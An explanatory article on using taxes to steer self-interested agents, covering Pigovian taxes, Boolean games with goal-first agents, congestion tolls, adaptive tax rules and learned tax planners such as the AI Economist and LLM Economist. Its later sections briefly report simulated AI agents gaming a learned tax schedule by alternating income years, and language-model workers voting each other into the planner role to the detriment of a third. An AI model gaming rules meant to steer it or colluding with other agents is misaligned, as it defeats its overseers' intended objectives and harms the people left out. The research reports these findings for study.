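# Taxing Actions to Steer Self-Interested Agents in Multi-Agent Systems

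## What is a tax on an action, and what kinds of agent does it face?

A tax on an action is a charge that an outsider places on something an agent can do, to make it less attractive to the agent. Governments tax alcohol, petrol and pollution in this way. Since 2011, a line of computer science research has studied such taxes in multi-agent systems, in which several decision-makers (people, companies, robots or programs) act in a shared environment and each pursues its own ends. The designer of such a system often cannot give the agents orders, but may be able to make some actions more expensive than others. If the designer chooses the charges well, self-interested agents will do what the designer wants.

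How well a tax steers agents depends on what they care about. A profit-seeking company will drop almost any activity if the tax on it is high enough. A rescue robot programmed to put the casualty first and its battery second will take a route that uses less battery if there is one, but will otherwise use as much battery as the route requires. Much of the theory depends on the difference between these two kinds of agent.

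### Pigou's corrective tax

The English economist Arthur Cecil Pigou set out the economic idea in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). For any extra bit of investment, he compared the private net product, what the investor gains, with the social net product, what everyone together gains. Self-interested investors consider only the private product, so where the two differ, they do too much of some things and too little of others. Pigou's examples of too much include keeping game on an estate whose rabbits overrun the neighbour's land, and building a factory in a residential quarter, which spoils the sites around it. He called such effects "uncharged disservices", and economists now call them negative externalities.

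Suppose a factory owner can earn 5 by making one more unit of a product, but the smoke and noise would do the neighbours harm worth 8. The owner does not pay for that harm, so the owner makes the unit, and the town as a whole is 3 worse off. If the government charges the owner 8 for each unit, the owner would lose 3 by making it, and so does not make it.

A tax of 6 would also have stopped this unit, but it would be too low for some of the factory's other units. The owner would still make a unit that earns 7, even though it does 8 of harm to the neighbours. A tax of 12 would be too high, because the owner would not make a unit that earns 10, even though making it would leave everyone together 2 better off. With a tax of 8, the owner makes exactly those units that earn more than the harm they do. A tax equal to the harm that one more unit does to other people is called a Pigovian tax. To set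 it, the government needs to know the harm, but not how much the owner earns.

Pigou saw that private contracts could not close the gap, because the people harmed are not parties to them. He thought the State could close it by taxing harmful activities and paying bounties (subsidies) for useful ones, and he gave as an example the special taxes that nearly all countries put on the alcohol trade. Where many private interests interlock, as in town planning, he thought taxes and bounties were not enough and wanted an authority with direct control over what people build.

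### From an economy to a game

The same reasoning applies to agents other than factories, and game theory gives a general way to describe their choices. *Complexity of mixed equilibria in Boolean games* (Ianovski, 2016) defines a game as a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a utility function for each player, which assigns a number to every combination of choices according to how much that player likes it. A combination of choices, one per player, is an outcome. An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if no single player would gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. A game can have several equilibria, and the definition does not determine which one the players will reach. The work on taxes mostly considers pure strategies, in which a player picks a definite action rather than choosing at random, and some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies.

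The Prisoner's Dilemma, here with Ianovski's numbers, shows how a tax can change an equilibrium. Two prisoners each decide whether to talk to the police or stay silent. If both stay silent, each gets −1, a short jail term. If only one talks, the talker goes free with 0 and the other gets −5. If both talk, each gets −4. Talking is better by 1 whatever the other prisoner does, so the only equilibrium is for both to talk, although both would be better off if both stayed silent.

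If an outsider charges each prisoner more than 1 for talking, silence becomes the better choice whatever the other does, so both stay silent and neither pays. A Pigovian tax would be 4, because one prisoner's talking lowers the other's payoff by 4 (from −1 to −5, or from 0 to −4), but an outsider who only wants silence can charge just over 1. The outsider can also use a tax to reach a goal that has nothing to do with correcting harm. For example, if it wants exactly one prisoner to talk, it can charge only the first prisoner. The first then stays silent while the second talks and goes free, and this is the only equilibrium.

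The multi-agent literature calls the outsider the principal and what it wants its objective. *Designing Incentives for Boolean Games* (Endriss, Kraus and colleagues, 2011) formalized this set-up, and *Incentive engineering for Boolean games* (Wooldridge, Endriss and colleagues, 2013) developed it further. Pigou wanted to maximize the national dividend, roughly the national income, but the principal's objective can be any property of the outcome that a logical formula can express, and it need not benefit anybody. The size of the tax depends on what will change the agents' behavior, so the principal does not need to estimate a harm.

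*Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, 2023) cites Pigovian taxes on carbon emissions, road congestion and river pollution as the prominent example of the kind of intervention it studies. Wooldridge and colleagues had earlier drawn a parallel with the tax on individual currency trades that James Tobin proposed in 1978 to discourage speculation. A Tobin tax is hard to set because too low a rate has too little effect and too high a rate starts to damage the market. A principal must also decide how high to set its taxes, though the answer is easier to compute in the model below.

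The principal cannot add or remove actions or change what the agents want; it can only add charges, which are never negative. *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Hyland, 2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis, contrasts this with much of mechanism design, the branch of economics in which the designer writes the rules of the interaction. For example, a country that misses its environmental targets cannot redesign its whole economy, but it can tax companies by how much they pollute. The thesis also argues that, because nobody controls every member of a large group of people and programs, changing their incentives is the main way to influence them short of altering their brains or source code.

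Another assumption is that the principal knows the agents' goals and the actions open to them. Getting agents to report their preferences truthfully is a separate problem with a large literature on truth-telling mechanisms.

### Agents that trade off and agents that do not

The factory owner cares about money, and a tax is money, so the owner can compare the tax directly with the gain from an action. The prisoners can do the same with years in jail. An agent that weighs costs against gains in this way is called a trade-off agent, and a large enough tax can change any of its choices. Most economic models of incentives and the usual analysis of road tolls assume agents like this.

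Endriss and colleagues assumed something different. Their agents have a goal, and each agent

- prefers every outcome that reaches its goal to every outcome that does not;
- among outcomes that reach the goal, prefers the one with the lower expense;
- among outcomes that miss the goal, again prefers the one with the lower expense.

Such preferences are called lexicographic because they work like dictionary order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. If the factory owner were a lexicographic agent whose goal was to make the unit, neither a tax of 8 nor a tax of 8 million would change the owner's decision.

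Is this a sensible picture of anybody? Wooldridge and colleagues defend it with the goal of staying alive, which no tax would persuade a person to abandon. The example works because the goal is so extreme. Most people would give up delivering a parcel by noon for a large enough sum. Their other argument is that if taxes gave complete control over preferences, the principal's problem would be trivial, since it could choose any outcome it liked and put an enormous charge on everything else. That is a good reason to find lexicographic agents interesting, but it is no evidence that agents are like that. (Nor is the problem always trivial with trade-off agents, once there are limits on what the principal can charge for.)

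The assumption fits some machines better than it fits people. Wooldridge and colleagues mention robots that each have a single job, such as rescuing someone or photographing a location, and should do it at the lowest possible cost. Hyland and colleagues describe two robots on a grid that are programmed never to crash into another robot and, secondarily, to keep their average costs down. Hyland considers a group of autonomous agents that divide up maths or programming problems a natural case, since each problem has a definite yes-or-no result and the cost is the computing power it takes. In all of these examples the builder has specified one requirement as hard and the other as soft, so the agent is lexicographic by construction, though a real system may not behave as specified.

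### The Boolean game with costs

To say exactly what taxes can do to such agents, Wooldridge and colleagues use Boolean games, in which every action consists of setting variables to true or false. Harrenstein and others had introduced these games earlier, without costs. The version with costs has four ingredients:

- a set of players, numbered 1 to n;
- a set of variables p, q, r and so on, each under the control of exactly one player, who alone decides whether it is true or false;
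- for each player a goal, which is a logical formula over the variables, such as "q or r";
- a marginal cost c(p, b) for every variable p and each value b, which the player in control of p pays for giving p that value. Costs are zero or positive.

A player's goal may contain variables that other players control, which makes the interaction a game. One player can depend entirely on another for its success. A player may also control variables that matter to every player except itself.

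Boolean games are a compact format. Twenty variables give more than a million outcomes, and a utility table would need an entry for every player in each one, whereas each goal may fit on a single line. Ianovski gives this succinctness as the reason to study Boolean games, since an explicit table soon becomes too big for anything but teaching.

Players have costs as well as goals because, without costs, a player that cannot reach its goal would have no reason to prefer one choice to another. Most agents in that position would still prefer the less costly choice. Costs also give taxes something to act on. Endriss and colleagues think of costs as coming from within the game and taxes as coming from outside it, but the distinction makes no mathematical difference. If a principal set all costs to zero and added each old cost to the tax on the same action, every equilibrium would stay the same.

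A taxation scheme is a function τ that assigns a non-negative charge τ(p, b) to every variable p and value b. The player in control of p pays τ(p, b) if it sets p to b. A player with several variables pays the sum of the charges on the values it chooses. Its total expense is

e = cost + tax,

where both terms are sums over its own variables. A player's bill therefore depends only on what it does itself. Wooldridge and colleagues note that taxes could instead depend on the whole outcome, so that one player's charge would vary with what the others do, and they choose the simpler form. Hyland and colleagues later allowed charges on joint actions. In the simpler form, what steers a player is the difference between the tax on making a variable true and the tax on making it false. Raise both by the same amount and the player pays more and chooses as before.

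Preferences now need a number. Let μ be the player's largest possible expense, which is what it would pay, taxes included, if it made its dearest combination of choices. Its utility is then

u = 1 + μ − e, if the outcome makes its goal true;

u = −e, if it does not.

Under this formula, a player always prefers reaching its goal to missing it, whatever the tax. No expense can exceed μ, so μ − e is at least 0, and a player that reaches its goal has a utility of at least 1. No expense can be negative, so a player that misses its goal has a utility of at most 0. Between two outcomes that both reach the goal, or both miss it, the player prefers the one with the lower expense, because a lower e gives a higher u.

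Because μ includes the taxes, raising a tax may also raise μ, and with it the bonus for reaching the goal. The tax can never exceed this bonus. Suppose a player has one variable, and the only value that reaches its goal carries a tax of a million, with no other costs. Then μ is also a million, so success yields 1 + 1,000,000 − 1,000,000 = 1, while failing for free yields 0. A trade-off agent would instead value the goal at a fixed number, say 50, and a tax of 51 would make it give up.

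The model uses only the order of the utility numbers, so they don't measure amounts of happiness. Any rescaling that keeps the order gives the same equilibria. The formula also gives no way to add one player's utility to another's and judge whether a tax is beneficial overall, which is the question Pigou's tax addresses.

The formula also shows two cases in which taxes can still influence a player. If a player has more than one way of reaching its goal, taxes can determine which one it picks. If it cannot reach its goal given what the others are doing, it cares only about cost, so in any equilibrium it makes its cheapest choice, which the principal determines through the tax. The objectives that can be achieved in these two ways can be characterized exactly, but a small case already shows what a tax can and cannot do.

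### A game with two players and three variables

In an example from Wooldridge and colleagues, player 1 controls the variable p, and player 2 controls q and r. Player 1's goal is q, and player 2's goal is "q or r". Player 1's goal depends wholly on a variable that player 2 controls, and p appears in neither player's goal. Player 2 can reach its goal without help.

If all actions are free, player 2 loses nothing by setting q true, and then both players get what they want. That outcome is an equilibrium. The outcome in which player 2 sets only r true and player 1 doesn't get what it wants is also an equilibrium, because player 2 has no reason to prefer one over the other.

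Now suppose that setting q true costs 10, while everything else remains free. Player 2 can reach its goal by setting q true for 10 or r true for nothing, so it sets r true and q false. Player 1 misses its goal and can do nothing about it. Suppose the principal wants both players to reach their goals, which here just means that q is true. A tax of more than 10 on setting r true, such as 11, makes q the cheaper option for player 2.

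The table gives player 2's expense e and utility u for each of its four choices with no tax, with the tax of 11, and with a tax of 1,000 on setting q true and another 1,000 on setting r true. The largest expense μ is 10 in the first case, 21 in the second and 2,010 in the third.

| Player 2's choice | Reaches its goal? | No tax | Tax of 11 on r true | Tax of 1,000 on q true and on r true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
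| q true, r true | yes | e = 10, u = 1 | e = 21, u = 1 | e = 2,010, u = 1 |
| q true, r false | yes | e = 10, u = 1 | e = 10, u = 12 | e = 1,010, u = 1,001 |
| q false, r true | yes | e = 0, u = 11 | e = 11, u = 11 | e = 1,000, u = 1,011 |
| q false, r false | no | e = 0, u = 0 | e = 0, u = 0 | e = 0, u = 0 |

A tax of 11 moves player 2's best choice from the third row to the second. Player 2 then sets q true and r false, and both players reach their goals. At a tax of exactly 10, the two rows would tie and either choice could be part of an equilibrium, so the principal has to set the tax above 10.

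Wooldridge and colleagues concede that this might seem harsh on player 2, who pays for player 1's success, though player 2 still reaches its own goal. Under this scheme player 2 pays no tax, because it avoids the taxed action, but it does bear the cost of 10 for setting q true. Pigou's figure of 8 measured the neighbours' loss, whereas the tax of 11 here is based on what player 2 saves by not setting q true. Player 1's loss plays no part in the calculation, because the model puts no price on it.

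No tax can make player 2 set both variables false. The last column shows an attempt that charges 1,000 for setting either variable true and nothing for leaving both false. Player 2 pays the 1,000 and sets r true, as it did with no tax. It would even prefer setting both variables true, at an expense of 2,010, to setting both false. Setting both false misses the goal, so it gives player 2 a utility of at most 0 under any tax. Each of the other three choices reaches the goal and gives a utility of at least 1. Player 2 can always switch to one of them on its own, so an outcome with both variables false is never an equilibrium.

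A trade-off agent in player 2's place would react differently, and not always in the principal's favour. If it values reaching its goal at 50, the charge of 1,000 on both routes works, because the agent sets both variables false and keeps its money. The modest tax of 11 on r also works, since going through q leaves it with 40 and going through r leaves it with 39. But if it values the goal at only 5, the tax on r fails. With no tax, it sets r true and gains 5. With the tax, going through q leaves it at −5 and going through r at −6, so it sets both variables false and neither player reaches its goal. The lexicographic player 2 would never have given up its goal, and the principal was implicitly relying on that. To make a player 2 that values its goal at 5 set q true, the principal has to put the tax of 11 on setting q false instead. Giving up then costs 11 and going through r leaves it at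 −6, so its best option is to set q true, which leaves it at −5.

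## How well do taxes steer agents that weigh costs against gains?

A principal that knows how much harm each action does can set taxes that lead trade-off agents to choices that minimize their total cost. Road traffic is the standard example, because drivers weigh time against money and each driver slows down the others. Economists and computer scientists still use a comparison of two roads that Pigou made in the first edition of his book.

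### The marginal-cost toll

Suppose that x units of traffic use a road and that each trip takes a time t(x), which rises with x. Together the drivers spend x·t(x). If each driver is a tiny part of the traffic, one more driver raises the total at the rate

t(x) + x·t′(x),

where t′(x) is how fast the trip lengthens as traffic grows. The first term is the new driver's own travel time, which the driver takes into account. The second is the delay to everyone else on the road, which the driver ignores. A toll of x·t′(x) puts the missing term on the driver's bill. This is the marginal-cost toll, the form a Pigovian tax takes on a road. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005), in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*, describe it as charging each user for the congestion that its presence causes.

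With the toll in place, drivers switch routes until every route in use has the same sum of time and toll, and no unused route has a lower one. This sum equals the time that one more driver on the route would add to all drivers' total travel time. Moving a driver from one route to another therefore can't lower the total, and as long as x·t(x) curves upwards on every road, the total is at its minimum. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) treats this as a well-known result.

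Take 1,000 drivers and count them together as one unit of traffic. They can choose between two roads. The first always takes an hour. The second takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it. The second road is never slower than the first, so all the drivers take it, x is 1, and everyone spends an hour. The average time for any share x is

(1 − x)·1 + x·x = 1 − x + x²,

which is lowest at x = 1/2. Half the drivers then spend an hour, the other half spend half an hour, and the average is 3/4. Without a toll the drivers don't stay there, because anyone on the first road could save time by moving to the second.

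On the second road, t(x) = x and t′(x) = 1, so the marginal-cost toll is x, measured in hours at the drivers' own value of time. A driver on that road now bears x + x = 2x, and drivers spread out until 2x = 1, which gives x = 1/2. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses this toll, which varies with traffic and equals 1/2 at the optimum. A fixed toll of 1/2 gives the same split, because x + 1/2 = 1 also has the solution x = 1/2. But if an improvement cuts the first road to 0.8 hours, the best share of drivers on the second road becomes 0.4. The varying toll produces that share, while the fixed toll leaves only 0.3 of the drivers there.

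The toll alone leaves the drivers no better off. Those on the second road spend half an hour travelling and pay a toll worth another half hour, while those on the first road spend an hour, so everyone bears a cost of 1, just as before the toll. The average driver saves a quarter of an hour of travel, but the whole saving goes to whoever collects the toll, since half the drivers pay 1/2 each, an average of 1/4 per driver. The drivers gain only if the principal gives the money back. If all 1,000 drivers receive equal shares, for example, each bears a cost of 3/4. The refund must not depend on the road, because refunding only those who paid the toll would cancel it and send everyone back to the second road.

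In light traffic, the toll can hurt drivers without improving their routes. If the total traffic r is no more than 1/2, everyone should take the second road, and everyone does, with or without a toll. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* notes that the toll still doubles the drivers' total burden, including the toll itself, from r² to 2r².

Computer scientists measure the room for improvement with the price of anarchy, the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. In the two-road case it is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. According to Garrido-Merchán, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 on any network where each road's travel time is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic and each driver is a tiny part of the whole. The same bound holds for agents that never reach an equilibrium but learn by a no-regret method, meaning that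 over time each does about as well as its best fixed choice in hindsight. A perfect toll on such networks can therefore save at most a quarter of the travel time.

### When the toll goes wrong

To set the toll, the principal must know how much an extra driver delays the others. It must also convert that delay into money, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose it assumes that an hour is worth 10 dollars to a driver, when it is actually worth 20. The toll is then half what it should be, drivers settle where x + x/2 = 1, and two thirds of them take the second road. If an hour is worth only 5 dollars, the toll is twice what it should be and one third take the second road. In both cases the average time is 7/9, or about 0.78, which is close to the best possible 0.75.

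That example is an easy case because all the drivers are alike. When some drivers value their time more than others, marginal-cost tolls can cause more congestion on some networks than no toll at all. *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (2019) looks for tolls that avoid this without relying on a map of the network. The tolls it finds reduce worst-case congestion only modestly, though they can reach the optimum when all users are equally sensitive to money. When the least sensitive users hardly care about money compared with the most sensitive, the tolls don't reduce worst-case congestion at all.

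The derivation also assumed that each driver is a tiny part of the traffic. With a few large agents, the toll can create a bad equilibrium that did not exist before. Imagine two delivery vans and two roads, P and Q. Each road takes one hour with one van on it and two hours with both. The first van's short route is P, and its long route is Q plus a private stretch of 1.5 hours. The second van's short route is Q, and its long route is P plus its own private stretch of 1.5 hours.

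Without a toll, the only equilibrium is for both vans to take their short routes, for a total of 2 hours. If both were on their long routes, each would spend 2.5 hours, and either could cut that to 2 by moving to its short route and sharing the road. Under the marginal-cost toll, a van that shares a road pays 1, because it delays the other by an hour. Sharing then costs 2 + 1 = 3, which is more than 2.5, so both vans staying on their long routes is also an equilibrium, with a total of 5 hours. Both taking their short routes is still an equilibrium, but the vans may not end up there.

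*Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) calculates the worst case across all such games. The table gives the paper's prices of anarchy for finite numbers of agents. Each toll in the table uses only information about the road it applies to.

| Travel time grows with | No toll | Marginal-cost toll | Best fixed toll | Best toll that varies with traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
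| traffic | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.15 | 2.012 |
| up to its square | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.33 | 5.101 |
| up to its cube | 41.54 | 57.36 | 18.36 | 15.551 |

In every row the marginal-cost toll is worse than no toll, though it always keeps at least one equilibrium optimal. Paccagnan and colleagues compute better tolls with a linear program. For the first row, an earlier toll that uses information about the whole network reaches 2, barely better than 2.012. These are worst cases over all possible networks, so an ordinary network may do much better. If the network stays the same while the number of drivers grows, marginal-cost tolls become optimal, so they suit many small agents much better than a few large ones.

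### Coase's objection

Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the people involved may not need a tax. Suppose the factory earns 5 from a unit that does 8 of harm to the neighbours. If the factory has the right to pollute, the neighbours can offer it 6 not to make the unit, and both sides gain. If the neighbours have the right to clean air, the factory would have to pay them at least 8 for permission, so again it doesn't make the unit. If the unit earns 10, the factory makes it whoever holds the right. When bargaining is free, the law determines who pays whom but not what the factory produces.

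Coase also thought that a tax may fall on the wrong party. Suppose the neighbours could prevent all of the harm with filters that cost 3. Ideally, the factory makes the unit and earns 5, and somebody buys the filters, for a combined gain of 2. A tax of 8 closes the factory instead, and nobody buys filters. A tax can also make things worse when the parties can bargain. If the unit earns 10 and the tax is 8, the factory keeps only 2, so the neighbours can pay it 3 to stop. The neighbours gain, but the unit was worth 2 more than the harm it did.

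The usual reply is that bargaining is rarely free and gets harder as the number of parties grows. The 1,000 drivers could in principle reach the best split on their own. Each of the 500 who stay on the second road would pay one of the 500 who leave the money value of a quarter of an hour. Everyone would then bear 3/4 of an hour, counting the payment, as with the toll and an equal refund. But each driver would rather use the faster road and let the others pay, and if even a few drivers are left out of the contract, more will be tempted to leave it.

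Economists point out two more problems with bargaining. People may hide what an outcome is worth to them to get a better price, and a deal that would benefit both sides can then fail. People may also make wasteful investments because they expect to bargain later. For example, a factory owner might build a plant next to a residential area partly to be paid for not running it.

Bargaining also requires settled property rights. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, describes a result by Scheid and colleagues about two agents that must learn their payoffs as they act. Without property rights, they may be unable to reach the outcome with the highest total payoff, because neither counts the harm it does to the other. With suitable payments between them, a version of Coase's result holds again.

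Coase's objection is therefore strongest when there are few agents and they can easily make binding deals. This is also where the marginal-cost toll gives the weakest guarantees, as the two vans show. Programs can exchange offers faster than people can, which reduces one obstacle to bargaining, but a program can still leave the others to pay.

### Taxes that adjust while the agents learn

In the examples so far, the principal worked out the right toll in advance and the drivers went straight to equilibrium. In practice, the principal may know only what it observes each day, and agents take time to adapt. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) proposes that in each round the principal measure the harm each agent is currently doing and move that agent's tax part of the way towards that amount.

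In their model for a finite number of agents, agent i chooses a number x_i, such as how much electricity to use, and bears a cost ℓ_i(x) that depends on everyone's choices. It also pays p_i·x_i, where p_i is its tax rate. (The rate can be negative, in which case it is a subsidy.) The principal wants to minimize a social cost Φ(x). The externality of agent i is the difference between what a small increase in x_i costs society and what it costs the agent:

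e_i(x) = ∂Φ/∂x_i − ∂ℓ_i/∂x_i.

In round k the tax changes to

p_i(k+1) = (1 − β_k)·p_i(k) + β_k·e_i(x(k)),

where β_k is a step size between 0 and 1. Meanwhile the agents move their choices by a step size γ_k towards whatever their learning method recommends under the current tax.

If the process comes to rest, each agent's tax equals its externality. The agent's own marginal cost plus the tax then equals the marginal social cost, so its incentives match the principal's. Maheshwari and colleagues prove that there is exactly one such resting point and that it minimizes Φ. They assume that each set of taxes leads to a single equilibrium, which shifts smoothly as the taxes change, and that Φ is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with one lowest point). With a finite number of agents, they also assume that the possible choices are bounded.

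The two-road case illustrates the rule, although it lies just outside their routing theorem, which requires travel time to rise with traffic on every road. The toll starts at zero, the step size is 0.1, and the drivers settle after each change. At first everyone is on the second road and the externality is 1, so the toll rises to 0.1. The share on the second road and the externality then both fall to 0.9, so the toll rises to 0.18. After five rounds the toll is about 0.34 and the average time is about 0.78. After ten rounds they are about 0.45 and 0.753. The toll approaches 1/2, though the principal never calculates that number.

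With a step size of 1, the toll would never settle. It jumps from 0 to 1, all the drivers leave the second road, the externality there drops to 0, and the toll drops to 0 with it. The drivers then all return, and the cycle repeats forever with an average travel time of 1.

Taxes can also steer agents poorly if they change before the agents have finished responding, because the principal then measures the harm from behavior that is about to change. Maheshwari and colleagues therefore update the taxes on a slower timescale than the agents' actions. Both step sizes shrink over time, but the tax's step β_k shrinks faster than the agents' step γ_k, so the ratio β_k/γ_k goes to zero. For example, γ_k could be k^(−0.6) and β_k could be k^(−0.9). By round 1,000, the agents move 1.6% of the way towards their new choice in each round, while the tax moves only 0.2% of the way towards the externality.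 The agents can then treat the tax as almost constant, and the principal can treat the agents as if they were always at equilibrium.

The process converges if three further conditions hold:

- for any fixed taxes, the agents' learning leads them to equilibrium from any starting point;
- if the agents were always at equilibrium, the slow movement of the taxes would lead to the resting point;
- neither the choices nor the taxes grow without limit.

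The first condition is a strong assumption, and the proof relies on other research on learning in games for it. The condition holds for some common learning methods in some classes of games, and the principal doesn't need to know which method the agents use.

Maheshwari and colleagues prove that the other conditions hold in two classes of games. In the first, each agent's cost depends on its own choice and on a weighted sum of its neighbours' choices. The process converges from any starting point if, roughly, any two agents influence each other equally and each agent's own choice matters enough compared with its neighbours'. The principal can pick any target for the agents' choices in this game, whether or not it benefits them. The second class is road networks, where convergence is guaranteed only if the tolls start near the right values, the steps are small, and every lowest-cost route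 carries some traffic. An earlier version of the work, *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design* (2022), also covers Cournot competition, in which companies choose how much to produce and the total determines the price.

Many earlier methods adjust taxes in whichever direction lowers the social cost, but Maheshwari and colleagues show that these methods can get stuck. Suppose the travel time on each of two roads equals the share of drivers using it, so that the best split is half and half. If one toll exceeds the other by more than 1, all the drivers use the road with the lower toll. A small change in either toll moves nobody, so the method finds no direction that helps and leaves the tolls where they are. The externality rule does not get stuck here, because the externality is 1 on the full road and 0 on the empty one. It stops changing the tolls only when both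 are 1/2. On roads, the rule needs only the traffic on each road and how fast the travel time there rises with traffic.

Another assumption is that each agent responds to today's tax without considering how its behavior today affects its tax tomorrow. That is reasonable for one driver among thousands, but a large agent might hold back while the principal is measuring and resume its earlier behavior once the tax has come down.

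### Taxes that a program learns to set

A principal that can't measure externalities can still try out taxes and keep the ones that work. Since 2018, researchers have trained programs to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a high reward. These experiments run almost entirely in simulation. The simulated agents nearly always have a numerical reward that the tax changes directly, so they weigh costs against gains by design.

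*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) studies small two-player dilemmas in the Prisoner's Dilemma family. A planning agent observes the players' actions and gives them extra rewards or penalties to raise the sum of their rewards. It chooses these incentives by predicting how the players will update their behavior in the next learning step. The players learned to cooperate in all the games, whereas the same learners without a planner learned to defect.

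*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports runs of 4,000 episodes in three such games. At first, the planner rewards the players for cooperating. Once they usually cooperate, these rewards add up to a large total, while penalties for defection add up to almost nothing because players rarely defect. The planner then stops the rewards and keeps the penalties.

With the planner then switched off for another 4,000 episodes, cooperation lasted in some games and fell apart in others. The likely reason is that mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it needs a permanent charge to sustain it. In a game where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, the planner only has to get the players there once.

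#### The AI Economist

The best-known larger-scale attempt is the AI Economist, which a team led by Salesforce Research built to set income taxes. Its taxes mainly redistribute money and, unlike Pigou's, don't target a harm. But it faces the same difficulty as an adaptive toll, because the agents change their behavior whenever the tax changes.

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott et al., 2021) simulates a world in which 4 or 10 agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for money. Each agent is a neural network that learns to maximize its own utility, which rises with its money after tax and falls with its labor. A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, another neural network, the planner, sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue is shared equally among the agents.

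Training the agents and the planner at once is unstable. The team therefore exposes the agents to highly random taxes early in training, so that they learn to respond to many different rates before the planner starts to optimize. This approach resembles the adaptive toll's use of two timescales.

The planner competed with three baselines: no taxes, a simplified version of the US federal income tax, and the Saez formula. The formula, by the economist Emmanuel Saez, derives the best tax rates from the distribution of incomes and from how strongly incomes respond to taxes. In a simple economy where 100 agents each make a single choice of how much to work, the formula is known to be optimal, and the planner arrived at nearly the same taxes. In the building world it did better than the formula on both of the objectives the team tried:

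| Gain over the Saez formula | 4 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility, weighted towards low earners | over 8% | over 2% |
| Equality times productivity | over 12% | 8.6% |

The formula needs an estimate of how strongly incomes respond to taxes. A standard regression gave about 0.87, but to make the comparison fairer to the formula, Zheng and colleagues searched for the value that worked best, about 3, and used that for the baseline. They attribute much of the gap between the two values to effects that the formula leaves out. For instance, when the tax on high incomes went up, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone, prices fell, and the two least skilled agents earned less, although their incomes were far below that bracket.

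The agents also learned to game the tax. In the four-agent world, the learned schedule had its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest rates in the brackets just below and just above. An agent could lower its total bill by alternating years of high and low income instead of earning the same amount every year. The team did not see this under the US schedule, where rates rise with income, so uneven earnings don't help. In the journal version, *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) distinguish such gaming from tax evasion, which was not possible in the simulation because agents had no way to hide income. They also say their conclusions are not meant for real economies.

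The first version of the work offers a little evidence of how much of the advantage survives outside the simulation. With simulated agents, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) reported in *The AI Economist* a 16% better trade-off between equality and productivity than the baselines. When they tried a learned tax on human participants recruited online, the trade-off was only similar to that of the Saez formula, though welfare weighted towards low earners was higher. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of the taxes depends on the measure of welfare chosen and on people having no responses beyond those in the model. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) similarly note in *Deep mechanism design*, a review of the field, that data from a simulation are only as good as the model behind them.

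#### Language models as taxpayers and planners

More recent experiments replace the specially trained networks with language models. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 workers with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Each worker had a skill level based on US census data and a short biography, and chose how many hours to work each week. Another copy of the model acted as the planner and changed the tax rates once per simulated tax year. The planner's objective was the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by the worker's income, which gives low earners much more weight.

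The length of the tax year mattered a great deal. With 8 steps per year the planner reached 62.3% of the best welfare, with 64 steps 84.9%, and with 128 steps 90.0%. Doubling the year again brought no further gain. Karten and colleagues found that workers needed about 120 steps to adjust to a new tax, so the result fits the rule that taxes should move more slowly than the agents. (The runs with short years were also much shorter overall, at 310 steps against 6,000, which may account for part of the difference.)

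With the seven US tax brackets, the learned schedule raised welfare by 93% over the actual 2024 US rates. Those rates are a weak baseline because nobody designed them for this objective. A Saez-style schedule, which the researchers found by adjusting the planner's result and keeping the best variant, raised welfare by 114%. In these tests the planner came close to the Saez solutions but stayed below them, although the abstract describes it as improving on them.

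It is also unclear how far the workers responded to the tax by themselves. In an example prompt, a worker reads that its last cut in hours lowered its utility and that it therefore needs to work more, so the simulator supplied part of the reasoning. In another test, the workers elected the planner from among themselves. In a group of three, two workers kept voting each other into office and the third ended up with about 25% less utility, so a tax that works as the planner intends can still benefit only the planner's allies.

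*TaxAgent* (2025) also uses a language model as the tax planner and reports more equality without a substantial loss of productivity.

#### Populations that learn under a contract

Two works from 2026 return to agents that learn by reinforcement. In one, Helou studies a principal that pays an agent to change its behavior when the agent's actions alter the environment over time, as pollution does. The principal first experiments to learn which payments change the agent's choices, then uses those payments to steer it. Under some conditions on how the agent learns and explores, the average shortfall from the best possible welfare goes to zero. The accompanying simulation shows only that a simple subsidy for a polluting agent does better than no payments.

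*Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses Clean-up, a game in which apples grow only if somebody keeps a river clean. Five harvesters collect the apples. The principal can recruit up to five cleaners and pay them from a tax on the harvesters' rewards, but each cleaner must expect a total reward of at least zero. Testing each combination of tax and recruits means retraining the whole population from scratch, so the researchers use a statistical method that picks the most informative combinations and needs only 20 tests per run.

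The best contract it found had five cleaners and a tax of 0.04. Each harvester earned 49.96 on average after the tax, against 30.27 with no cleaners. The gain seems to be many times larger than the tax, but most of it may come from the five extra workers, since the baseline had neither them nor the tax. A comparison with five cleaners and no tax would separate the two effects, though without pay the cleaners might have no reason to clean.

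## Which outcomes can taxes produce when agents put their goals first?

A lexicographic agent never gives up its goal to avoid a tax, so the principal can achieve fewer outcomes than it could with trade-off agents. For Boolean games, Wooldridge and colleagues worked out exactly which objectives the principal can still achieve.

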